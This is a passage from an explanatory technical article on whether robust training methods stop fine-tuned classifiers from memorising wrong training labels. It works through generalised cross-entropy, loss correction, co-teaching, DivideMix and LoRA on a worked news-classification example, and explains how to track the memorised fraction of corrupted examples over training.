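# Whether robust training reduces the memorisation of wrong labels, and how to measure it in fine-tuned models

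## Wrong labels and what it means to memorise them

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trains on inputs, such as sentences or photographs, that people, rules or programs have labelled, sometimes wrongly. A large neural network can memorise label noise, meaning that it learns the individual mistakes until it returns the wrong label it was given for nearly every mislabelled input. Researchers have proposed many robust training methods, which aim to limit the harm from label noise. They mostly judge these methods by accuracy on new data, which does not show whether the model memorised the wrong labels.

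Named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person, organisation and location, provides an example of wrong labels. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) used part of CoNLL-2003, a standard data set of news articles with the names marked. They compared the labels that 47 crowd workers had given this part with a corrected version. The workers had labelled "Swiss" as a location, which was the wrong type, treated "Sunday" as a name, and left "Olympic" unmarked. Even a version that kept the correct label whenever at least one worker had supplied it had a noise level of 15.3%.

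The three researchers then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, on these sentences. Fine-tuning continues a pre-trained model's training on a smaller labelled data set, usually for a handful of epochs, or passes through the whole set. The researchers measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of names found. After 100 epochs, its F1 score against the noisy labels was close to 1, so the model reproduced nearly all the workers' mistakes along with their correct labels.

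Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the prediction matches the observed label, so repeating a wrong label counts as a success. Test accuracy uses examples that played no part in training, and it is reliable only if their labels are correct. On a corrected test set, a model trained normally for 10 epochs on the version with 15.3% noise had an F1 of 86.7, compared with 94.0 for a model trained on corrected labels.

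### Kinds of label noise

Let y be the clean label of an input x, and ỹ the label the data set gives it. Label noise is then a probability P(ỹ | x, y), the chance that an input x with clean label y is given the label ỹ. When this probability varies with x, the noise is input-dependent (or instance-dependent). *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the reason to expect this in practice, since hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are mislabelled more often than easy ones of the same class. Class-dependent noise does not depend on x, so it can be written P(ỹ | y), a table of how often each class is mislabelled as each other class. For example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). Under uniform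 noise, every label flips with the same probability δ, and with K classes each wrong class has probability δ/(K−1).

Experimenters count uniform noise in different ways. Some redraw a share p of the labels from all K classes. The draw sometimes returns the clean label, so the real noise rate is p − p/K. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in a ten-class data set, a "corruption degree" of 20% yields 18% wrong labels, and one of 100% yields 90%.

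The noise described so far is simulated by a random rule. Real noise comes from the people or programs that did the labelling, and each source makes different kinds of errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues assembled six noisy versions of the same 5,885 training sentences.

| Source of the labels | Noise level | Most common error, as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert annotators | 5.5% | wrong entity type (74.0%) |
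| Crowd workers, keeping the correct label if any worker gave it | 15.3% | missed entity (59.6%) |
| Automatic matching against knowledge bases | 31.3% | missed entity (65.4%) |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | missed entity (61.9%) |
| Heuristics, name lists and older models | 40.4% | wrong entity type (36.3%) |
| GPT-3.5, with one worked example | 45.6% | ordinary words marked as entities (45.4%) |

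The noise level depends on whether it is measured over entities or tokens. The 5.5% for the expert labels refers to whole entities. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compared the original and corrected CoNLL-2003 labels token by token and found disagreement on 1.20% of 301,353 tokens. This figure is much lower because most words in a news article are not part of a name and are easy to label.

Other popular data sets have similar problems. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten test sets, with 2.9% for the IMDB film reviews and about 6% for the ImageNet validation images. An algorithm picked out suspect labels, five crowd workers looked at each, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them endorsed it. The workers rejected 725 of 1,310 suspect IMDB labels, but a majority agreed on a replacement for only 173. Chong,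 Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, put the same 1,310 reviews to crowd workers again with extra checks against careless answering, and the workers rejected only 541 labels. Some errors are clear, such as a review labelled negative that ends "Definitely would recommend", but for many others there is no agreed correct label to judge a model against. Error rates are much higher where a label depends on context. By its own guidelines, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) found errors in 23.3% of a topic-based sentiment set and 48.7% of a hate-speech set.

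The kind of label noise affects what a model learns from it. Chong and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the labels in a set of tweets tagged for parts of speech, using several methods, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, another pre-trained language model, on each version. Under uniform and class-dependent noise, accuracy on clean test data stayed high. With errors made by human annotators, it fell steadily as the noise rose, while accuracy on a test set containing the same sort of errors seemed to improve. Human errors correlate with features of the text, so a model can learn them as a rule. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) describes the same possibility for images, where a network may learn a systematic human error without memorising any single picture. Under a strict definition, therefore, a model has memorised an example's label if it would not give that label without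 that example in its training set.

### Random labels, and patterns before exceptions

Modern interest in the subject dates from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result without changing the training settings. A small Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy but scored 9.78% on the test set, about chance level. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

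Perfect training accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has memorised its training labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this troubled theorists: if such networks could express only simple rules, random labels should have produced high training error, but they did not. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixtures of true and random labels. The networks fitted all of them perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

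Regularisation techniques, which discourage a model from following its training data too closely, did little to prevent memorisation of random labels. With dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of them. The effect depended on the architecture, though, and AlexNet, an older image network, failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay.

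A network that can memorise does not necessarily do so on ordinary data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. On real images, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run or wrongly in nearly every run, which suggests that some examples fit patterns shared across the data and others do not. When random pixels replaced the images, the examples differed in how often they were classified correctly by no more than chance would predict.

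Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. Over the same period, the boundaries between the network's classes became more complex. The network learned shared patterns before individual exceptions, and many robust methods try to exploit the interval between the two.

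Dropout did best among the regularisers tested. It limited the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. However, the experiments compared networks trained only on random labels with networks trained only on the original ones, so they do not show how dropout affects the memorisation of a few wrong labels in a mostly correct data set.

Networks do not always learn patterns before they memorise. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) point to grokking, in which a network memorises heavily and generalises only much later. In a setting closer to everyday fine-tuning, Merdjanovska and colleagues saw an early stage without memorised errors only when the errors were simulated. With real errors, XLM-RoBERTa fitted the wrong labels from the start. They attribute this to patterns in the real errors. If they are right, a preference for learning patterns offers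 little protection against such errors.

### Three claims about a trained model

Authors who report success against label noise may mean that the model scores well on clean test data, that it does not reproduce the wrong labels it trained on, or that its weights and activations hold no trace of those labels. They often don't distinguish between these claims, even though any one of them can be true while another is false.

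A model can score well on unseen examples and still reproduce nearly all the wrong labels it was trained on. Du and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had a wrong sum. The finished models answered unseen additions almost perfectly and also returned almost all the wrong sums from training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-2, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews, reached 95.12% test accuracy with 30% of its training labels flipped and 94.12% with none flipped. (With 20% flipped it reached only 91.62%, so a one-point difference means little.) The fine-tuned model may never have adopted the flipped labels, or it may have stored them without harming its answers elsewhere. Its test accuracy is consistent with either.

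A model can also repeat few wrong labels because it has learned little. After a few training steps, it repeats hardly any, but it gets few of the correctly labelled examples right either. A low repetition rate is therefore a good result only if the model is also accurate on the correctly labelled part of the training set.

A network that has fitted wrong labels can still contain a good deal of information about the right ones, though this is hard to see from its output. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained image networks on partly or wholly shuffled labels, in most cases until the networks fitted them. They then used a simple geometric rule to classify test images directly from the activations of single layers. With one exception, at least one layer gave clearly better accuracy on the true labels than the network's own output did, even though the rule was derived from the corrupted labels.

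A wrong label might also survive inside a network whose outputs are all correct. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) provides partial evidence. Becker, Konrad and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture an arbitrary extra tag, trained a small add-on to read the tag from a network's activations, and penalised the network whenever the add-on succeeded. Applying the penalty at the last of 12 layers suppressed the signal there but made the tags easier to read in layers 2 to 6. The tags measure the information a network holds about individual pictures, not whether it has memorised wrong labels. But a stored wrong label would depend on such information, so a check at the output or the last layer could miss it.

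Measuring clean test accuracy requires a test set with trustworthy labels. Measuring reproduction requires the model's predictions on its own corrupted training examples, from which one can compute the memorised fraction, the share of those examples on which it predicts the wrong observed label. Detecting traces requires tools that examine the network's internals, and a tool that finds nothing may be too weak to detect them. Whether robust training reduces memorisation should be judged by reproduction and traces, with clean test accuracy as a check that the model still does its job.

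### When memorising helps

Memorising some labels can help a model classify new examples. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) observes that real data have a long tail, with many kinds of example that appear only once or twice. If a kind has a single training example, a model may have to memorise that example's label to get the next one right. A learning algorithm cannot easily tell such an example from a mislabelled one, because in both cases the rest of the data does not predict the label. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) found that image networks memorise outliers and wrong labels, but also pictures that markedly improved accuracy on similar test images. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, argue that current work still groups atypical but valid examples with noise, so techniques for suppressing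 the noise also discard examples worth keeping.

Becker and colleagues found the two effects in different settings using the same penalty. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and helped substantially when they added wrong labels to the training set. On the smaller CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy, and on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes the network could no longer predict the rare ones.

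Pre-trained language models show something similar without any penalty. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on CoNLL-2003. Shuffling 30% of the labels reduced validation performance by only 0.9% if training stopped before the model began to memorise. But when they removed most of the sentences containing a given entity type, BERT needed about 25 remaining examples before it predicted that type at all, and about 100 before its performance levelled off.

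## How robust training methods act on a wrongly labelled example

A robust training method reduces memorisation by changing how a corrupted example, one whose observed label is wrong, affects the model's weights. For example, a collection of news articles has four classes, World, Sport, Business and Technology, and one report of a football match has the observed label Business. Partway through fine-tuning, the model gives this article a probability of 0.95 for Sport, 0.02 each for World and Business, and 0.01 for Technology. How the next training step uses the article depends on the method, as does the expected shape of the memorisation curve, which plots the memorised fraction over training time.

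### Why a wrong label pulls hardest

A classifier computes a score, or logit, z_c for each class c. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_ỹ, where p_ỹ is the probability the model gives to the observed label ỹ. The gradient of this loss with respect to z_c is p_c − 1 for the observed class and p_c for every other class.

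Training moves the logits against the gradient. For the football report, it raises the Business logit by 0.98 and lowers the Sport logit by 0.95, in units of the step size, so Business gains 1.93 on Sport. With the correct label, Sport would gain only 0.07 on Business. In a batch of 100 articles that the model classifies this confidently, ten wrong labels would account for about three-quarters of the total when the sizes of these shifts are added up.

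Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, used this gradient to explain why networks trained from scratch learn patterns before exceptions. At first the network's predictions are all uncertain, so every example contributes about equally to the gradient and the correctly labelled majority sets its direction. As the network learns the correct labels, those examples contribute less and the wrongly labelled ones come to dominate. Liu and colleagues proved that even a linear classifier trained on data drawn from two round clusters goes through both phases and ends by memorising every wrong label. Ordinary training should therefore give a memorisation curve that stays low for a while and then climbs towards 1.

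A pre-trained model may have no such quiet phase. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, studied CLIP, which matches images to captions and can classify pictures without training on the task. If a picture of a car is labelled "dog", CLIP already gives "dog" a probability near zero, so the gradient from the wrong label is close to its maximum from the first step. A language model with a newly added classification layer starts with no strong preference among the labels, so the argument about the early phase should apply better to it.

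### Changing the loss

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced, weakens the pull of labels that the model finds improbable. The loss is

L_q = (1 − p_ỹ^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0, L_q becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is the mean absolute error, up to a constant factor. The gradient of L_q is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_ỹ^q. Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in most of their experiments. In the football report, the wrong label has a probability of 0.02, so its gradient is multiplied by 0.02^0.7, or about 0.065, and Business gains 0.12 on Sport instead of 1.93. An observed label with a probability of 0.95 keeps 96% of its cross-entropy gradient.

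The factor depends only on the label's probability, so it weakens improbable labels whether they are correct or wrong. Suppose another article reports the bankruptcy of a football club. Its label, Business, is correct, but the article's vocabulary leads the model to give Business a probability of 0.02. The factor also reduces this label's gradient by about 94%, although the model needs the label to learn that some articles about football clubs belong under Business. Under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7, the gradient on the label's own logit is largest when the label's probability is about 0.41, which means the model has already partly learned it.

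Robustness slows learning, and the slowdown grows with q. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 without adding any wrong labels. With the mean absolute error, its test accuracy peaked at 38.29% in 2,000 epochs, while with cross-entropy it reached 39.92% after seven. A flat memorisation curve under a robust loss could therefore result from slow learning.

Generalised cross-entropy delays memorisation but does not prevent it. The loss on the football report still reaches its minimum, zero, when the model gives Business a probability of 1. The multiplier also grows with that probability, so the wrong label has more influence on training once the model starts to favour it. The memorisation curve should stay low for much longer than under cross-entropy and may then climb. Zhang and Sabuncu saw no overfitting with q = 0.7 and a large network at noise rates up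 to 50%, but a smaller network, trained without data augmentation, did overfit.

They also proposed a truncated version, which makes the loss constant when p_ỹ is below a threshold, usually 0.5, so those examples contribute no gradient. Nearly every label is below the threshold early in training, so on CIFAR-10 they trained on the whole data set for the first 40 of 120 epochs before dropping any examples.

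A recent variant for pre-trained models applies the softmax function twice. Li, Qi and colleagues designed it for prompt tuning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains only a few vectors placed in front of each class name. The second softmax takes probabilities between 0 and 1 as input, so its output can never become extreme. Their bounds imply that the largest possible loss exceeds the smallest by exactly 1, whatever the number of classes, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. They proved that the gradient shrinks to zero as the model becomes certain of a class other than the observed one. For the football report, Business gains only 0.06 on Sport.

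This suits a model whose confident predictions are mostly right before fine-tuning. The memorisation curve should stay flat from the first step, because labels that contradict the model's most confident predictions affect training least. But where the pre-trained model is confidently wrong, correct labels can't change its predictions either, and fine-tuning is partly meant to correct such mistakes.

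Early-learning regularisation, the method that Liu and colleagues built on their analysis, keeps cross-entropy and adds a second force. For each example it stores a target t, a running average of the model's own predictions: after each update, t becomes βt + (1 − β)p, with β between 0 and 1. The loss for one example is then

−log p_ỹ + λ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩),

where ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum over classes of p_c × t_c, and λ sets the strength of the second term. That term falls as the prediction moves closer to the target. It adds λg to the gradient, and g simplifies to g_c = p_c (⟨p, t⟩ − t_c) / (1 − ⟨p, t⟩), which is negative for the class that dominates the target. Training therefore pushes that class up.

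Suppose the football report's target equals its current prediction and λ is 3. The Sport logit rises by 0.42 and the Business logit by 0.43, so the wrong label has almost no effect on the gap between them. The regulariser also keeps correctly labelled examples influencing training. Under cross-entropy alone, such an example has little effect once the model predicts its label confidently, but with the regulariser, Sport would gain 1.99 on Business if the report were labelled Sport.

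If the method works as described, the memorisation curve should stay low to the end of training, while the share of corrupted examples that the model classifies correctly keeps rising. But the curve depends on the targets, because the extra force is based only on earlier predictions and never on the observed label. If the model already predicts Business by the time the average settles, the force holds it there. A correctly labelled article that the model misread early on is just as hard to recover. Learning wrong labels early is a particular worry with real noise, since Merdjanovska and colleagues found that XLM-RoBERTa fitted real errors from the start.

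### Modelling the noise

Loss correction leaves the wrong label in place and adjusts the loss for how often labels are wrong. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard version, which uses a noise transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. If 30% of labels in the news collection are wrong, spread evenly over the other three classes, each diagonal entry of T is 0.7 and every other entry is 0.1.

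Forward correction multiplies the model's probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the observed label, so the loss is −log Σ_j T_jỹ p_j. For the football report, the sum is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.112. A model that gives Sport a probability of 0.98 therefore gives the observed label Business a probability of about 11%. This makes the loss smaller than without the correction, and Business gains 0.21 on Sport instead of 1.93.

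Backward correction computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies these losses by the inverse of T. In the example, the corrected loss for the label Business is 1.5 times its ordinary loss minus one-sixth of the sum of the other three. This strengthens the pull of the wrong label, with a gain of 2.60 for Business, but the correction works on average. An article like this one receives the label Sport 70% of the time and each other label 10% of the time. The gains for Sport, weighted by these frequencies, add up to 0.07, the same as cross-entropy gives with correct labels.

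The table compares the losses on the example. The first column of figures shows how far one step moves the model towards the wrong label. The second shows how far one step would move it towards Sport if the label were correct.

| Loss | Gain of Business over Sport, label Business (wrong) | Gain of Sport over Business, label Sport (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.93 | 0.07 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
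| Double softmax | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Early-learning regularisation, λ = 3 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| Forward correction, 30% uniform noise | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Backward correction, 30% uniform noise | 2.60 | 0.74 |

Patrini and colleagues proved that, with the right matrix, both corrections lead to the same best model as training on clean labels. The proof concerns the whole distribution of noisy data, in which the same kind of article appears with many different labels, but a real training set contains the football report once, with one label. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a network large enough to memorise its training set then minimises the forward-corrected loss by giving each observed label a probability of 1, as it would under cross-entropy. In the example, certainty about Sport gives a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30, and certainty about Business gives −log 0.7 = 0.36. Loss correction alone should therefore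 slow the rise of the memorisation curve, but a large model that trains for long enough should still memorise the wrong labels.

The matrix also gives the corrected model two predictions to compare with the observed labels. One is p, its estimate of the clean label, and the other is the output of the matrix, its estimate of the label an annotator would have given. If annotators called 60% of tigers cheetahs, a model that recognises every tiger would correctly predict "tiger" before the matrix and "cheetah" after it. The second prediction would match many wrong labels even though the model had memorised none of them. The memorised fraction should therefore come from p, the output that people use after training.

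With 30% uniform noise, a model that is certain of every example's clean label has an average corrected loss of 0.94, because it incurs a loss on each wrong label it has not memorised. An average well below 0.94 is a sign of memorisation.

The matrix is rarely known in advance. Patrini and colleagues first train a network without correction, then find an input that certainly belongs to class i and use the network's predicted probabilities for it as row i of the matrix. This works only if those probabilities reflect the real frequencies of the labels. A network that has already memorised its training labels gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the estimated matrix approaches one that corrects nothing. An earlier approach learned the matrix together with the network, as an extra final linear layer, but needed special techniques to train it. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels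 with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the two approaches as similar. A single matrix for the whole data set also can't represent noise that depends on the input.

### Dropping or replacing suspect labels

Other methods try to find the wrong labels and take them out of training. In Han, Yao and colleagues' *Co-teaching* (2018), two networks train side by side. For each batch, each network ranks the examples by loss and passes those with the smallest losses to the other network, which updates its weights only on those. The football report has a loss of 3.9, against 0.05 for an equally confident article with a correct label, so the networks discard it and it does not affect their weights.

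The share of examples kept in epoch T is R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/T_k, 1). Han and colleagues set τ to the noise rate, which they assumed they knew, and T_k to 10 epochs. With a noise rate of 20% and batches of 128, the networks keep almost every example at first, and from the tenth epoch they drop about 26 from each batch. The schedule relies on the early phase of training, because the losses carry little information at the very start, and once a network has memorised the wrong labels, its losses on those examples are as small as on the others.

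The second network is meant to keep selection errors from compounding. If a network trains on examples it selected itself, a wrongly labelled example that gets selected once will have a smaller loss and be more easily selected the next time. Two networks with different starting weights tend to make different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

The memorisation curve should be flat under this method, at a height that depends on the corrupted examples that get through and the model's ordinary errors. It may rise slightly in the first epochs because the networks still train on nearly everything then. Han and colleagues tracked a related quantity, the share of correct labels among the examples selected from each batch. This share describes the networks' training data, so it does not show whether a network has memorised the few wrong labels that remain.

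Selecting examples by loss favours easy ones. Liu and colleagues note that these already have small gradients, which slows learning, and that the selected set may be too narrow for the model to do well on new data. *LANE* (Sosea and Caragea, 2026) keeps every example and gives suspicious ones less weight, to avoid losing hard but correctly labelled texts.

LANE starts from the margin, the logit of the observed label minus the largest other logit. The margin is negative when the model scores another label higher. LANE makes a negative margin more negative when the two labels are far apart in meaning. In one example from the paper, two sentences labelled "fear" both have a margin of −0.6. The model scores "anger" highest for one, which gets an adjusted margin of −0.67, and "trust" highest for the other, which gets −1.15. LANE averages these margins over training and reduces the weight of examples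 whose average is below the mean of the negative averages. An example one standard deviation below that mean keeps 61% of its weight, and one three standard deviations below keeps about 1%.

Because few weights reach zero, the memorisation curve should rise slowly, and fastest for labels that are wrong but close to the right one. LANE penalises these labels least by design. This may be sensible when people disagree about the correct emotion, but it is less helpful for data like the expert-labelled version of CoNLL-2003, where most errors confused one type of name with another.

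Some methods give the discarded example a new label. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) fits two bell curves to the losses of all training examples and computes the probability w that each example belongs to the low-loss curve. It removes the labels of examples with w below 0.5. Two networks train together here as well, and each uses the other's division of the data.

If the football report has w = 0.05, DivideMix discards the label Business and averages both networks' predictions for several altered copies of the input. It then sharpens the average by squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the average matches the prediction in the example, the new target gives Sport 99.9%, so training on the article now moves the model towards the correct label. If the report instead passes the test with w = 0.6, the target mixes 60% of the observed label with 40% of the prediction.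 After sharpening, it still favours Business, with 72% to Sport's 28%.

If the model has already adopted some wrong labels, relabelling of this kind should make the memorisation curve fall. The model should also classify more of the corrupted examples correctly than it would with discarding alone. To check this, an experimenter has to compare the predictions with the original observed labels, because accuracy on the revised labels only measures agreement with the networks' earlier guesses. A wrong guess may also replace one error with another. For example, if the model moves the football report from Business to World, the memorised fraction falls but the prediction is still wrong.

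DivideMix can only divide the data if right and wrong labels have sufficiently different losses. It first trains on everything with cross-entropy, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. This warm-up worked when the noise was uniform. When the noise replaced labels with those of similar classes, such as deer labelled as horses, the network overfitted during the warm-up and became so confident that most losses were close to zero, and the two curves could no longer separate right labels from wrong ones. Li, Socher and Hoi added a penalty on confident predictions during the warm-up, which spread the losses out again. Real noise in fine-tuning data may cause the same problem, because it often confuses similar classes.

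In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024) try to avoid the problem in pre-trained image models by training only the last layer during the warm-up, using generalised cross-entropy. They then fit two curves to the losses, select an equal number of probably clean examples from each class, and fine-tune all the weights on these examples, repeating the selection every epoch. They chose this order after plotting the model's internal features on CIFAR-100. Full fine-tuning separated the classes more clearly when 10% of the labels were wrong, but mixed them up when 90% were wrong.

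In the first stage, training on the football report can only move the boundaries between classes, because the features that represent the report don't change. If the model already places it among other sports reports, the last layer can hardly classify it differently from them. The memorisation curve should stay low during this stage and rise in the second only to the extent that wrong labels remain after the selection.

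### Stopping early and training fewer weights

Early stopping ends training before the pull of the football report has had much effect, but leaves that pull as strong as in ordinary training. It relies on the two phases of training. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves that, in a network with one hidden layer, the first iterations fit the correct labels and essentially ignore the wrong ones, while the weights stay near their starting values. To fit the wrong labels, the weights must move much further, which takes many more steps. The theorem assumes that the inputs form tight clusters, each belonging to a single class. With two classes, it allows up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster to be wrong.

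Under early stopping, the memorisation curve should match that of ordinary training up to the stopping point and then end. A low final value reflects where on the curve training stopped, so the method gives no protection if the curve starts climbing at once. The stopping point is also hard to choose because the choice usually depends on a validation set that may contain the same kinds of errors as the training data.

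The last family limits what the model is able to change. Its best-known member is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised to make fine-tuning cheaper. A neural network stores most of its weights in matrices. LoRA leaves each pre-trained matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so that the model uses

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training updates only A and B. The rank r limits how complicated the change to the matrix can be. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. As the rank grows, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning.

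LoRA limits how much fine-tuning can change the weights, which might leave too little room to learn exceptions, although it wasn't designed to deal with label noise. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* attributes this explanation to the work on CleaR, a 2024 method for parameter-efficient fine-tuning on noisy data. Under this account, training still pushes the model to fit the football report's wrong label as strongly as it would without LoRA, but the small set of trainable weights can't fit that label without fitting many correctly labelled articles less well.

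Steele (2026) tries to make this argument precise in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*. A change of rank r to a d × k matrix has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, which is 12,224 in the example above. Steele argues that if a data set has more examples than this, the model cannot fit some labellings of it. This guarantee is weak, because the labelling in the training set may still be one the model can fit. It also concerns one matrix, while LoRA usually adapts many. For RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, Hu and colleagues trained about 300,000 numbers in all. Many fine-tuning sets contain far fewer wrong labels than that, so counting degrees of freedom doesn't by itself rule out memorising them.

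Steele's experiments are consistent with a limit that depends on rank. In a small language model fine-tuned for 50 epochs on news articles with randomly flipped labels, adapters of rank 2 and 4 stayed below 100% training accuracy at the higher noise rates, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close to 100% even with 40% noise. Without noise, all ranks exceeded 99%. If low rank works as described, the memorisation curve should rise later and level off below 1, at a height that increases with rank, and accuracy on correctly labelled examples should barely fall.

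Two recent methods use adapters to separate wrong labels from right ones. Steele trains a low-rank and a high-rank adapter on the same data and flags the examples that only the high-rank adapter fits. The football report would have a large loss under the low-rank adapter and a small one under the high-rank adapter. The method in *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) trains a "clean" adapter alongside a "noisy" one meant to learn the wrong labels. On a set of questions with 20% noise, the clean adapter memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an unprotected model did, and the noisy adapter memorised more. Anyone plotting a memorisation curve for such a system therefore has to state which adapter it describes, since one may have memorised a wrong label that the other has not.

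## Measuring memorisation during training: the memorised fraction and its curve

To draw a memorisation curve, an experimenter has to know the clean label of every training example. The usual solution is to start from data with trusted labels and corrupt some of them on purpose. For the news collection with its four classes, the experiment could go like this:

1. The experimenter takes 10,000 articles with trusted labels, picks 2,000 of them at random, and gives each of these a wrong label drawn from the other three classes.
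2. They store two labels for every article, the clean one and the observed one. For 8,000 articles the two are the same.
3. They train the model on the observed labels only.
4. After every epoch they pause training, switch off dropout and data augmentation, and record the model's prediction for all 10,000 articles.
5. They sort the predictions for the 2,000 corrupted articles into three groups: the observed label, the clean label, or something else.

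The football report labelled Business goes into the first group if the model predicts Business, the second if it predicts Sport, and the third if it predicts World or Technology.

The memorised fraction, M, is the share of corrupted examples for which the model predicts the observed, wrong label. The retained fraction, R, is the share for which it predicts the clean label. Clean fit, A, is the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled examples. With two classes, M and R add up to 1 because every prediction matches one of the two labels. With more classes, some predictions match neither.

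If the experimenter redraws labels from all four classes, any article whose new label happens to be correct counts as correctly labelled. Step 4 needs a separate pass because training software usually displays accuracy averaged over an epoch, during which the weights keep changing. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs, so it is better to measure every few hundred steps, as measuring once per epoch may miss the start of the curve.

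### What training accuracy leaves out

If r is the noise rate, the accuracy on the observed labels is

training accuracy = (1 − r) × A + r × M.

A model can therefore raise its training accuracy by learning correct labels or by memorising wrong ones. The table gives invented but plausible counts for three epochs of the news experiment.

| Epoch | Correctly labelled articles predicted correctly (of 8,000) | Corrupted: observed label (of 2,000) | Corrupted: clean label | Corrupted: neither | Training accuracy |
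|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 (A = 90%) | 60 (M = 3%) | 1,740 (R = 87%) | 200 | 72.6% |
| 2 | 7,760 (A = 97%) | 100 (M = 5%) | 1,840 (R = 92%) | 60 | 78.6% |
| 3 | 7,760 (A = 97%) | 700 (M = 35%) | 1,240 (R = 62%) | 60 | 84.6% |

Training accuracy rises by six points from epoch 1 to epoch 2 and by another six from epoch 2 to epoch 3. Nearly all of the first rise comes from correct labels, while all of the second comes from the model memorising 600 more wrong labels. Someone who saw only the last column would think training was going equally well throughout.

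Training accuracy limits M only loosely for most of training. With 20% noise, the correct labels can contribute at most 80 percentage points of accuracy. An accuracy of 84.6% therefore means that M is at least 23%, and an accuracy of 99% means that it is at least 95%. An accuracy below 80% sets no lower limit on M. The 78.6% in the table could also come from a model that repeats all 2,000 wrong labels and gets only 5,860 of the other 8,000 articles right.

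A low M is a good sign only when clean fit is high. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, plotted the two against each other for a range of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. Accuracy on clean test images rose with clean fit and fell with M. A good model therefore has high clean fit and low M. Identifying one requires the true labels, which is why the experiment starts from trusted data.

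### The curves of Liu and colleagues

The standard way to plot these fractions comes from Liu and colleagues, who used it to test early-learning regularisation. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random and plotted the correctly labelled and mislabelled images in separate panels. The panel for mislabelled images uses the same three groups as step 5 above.

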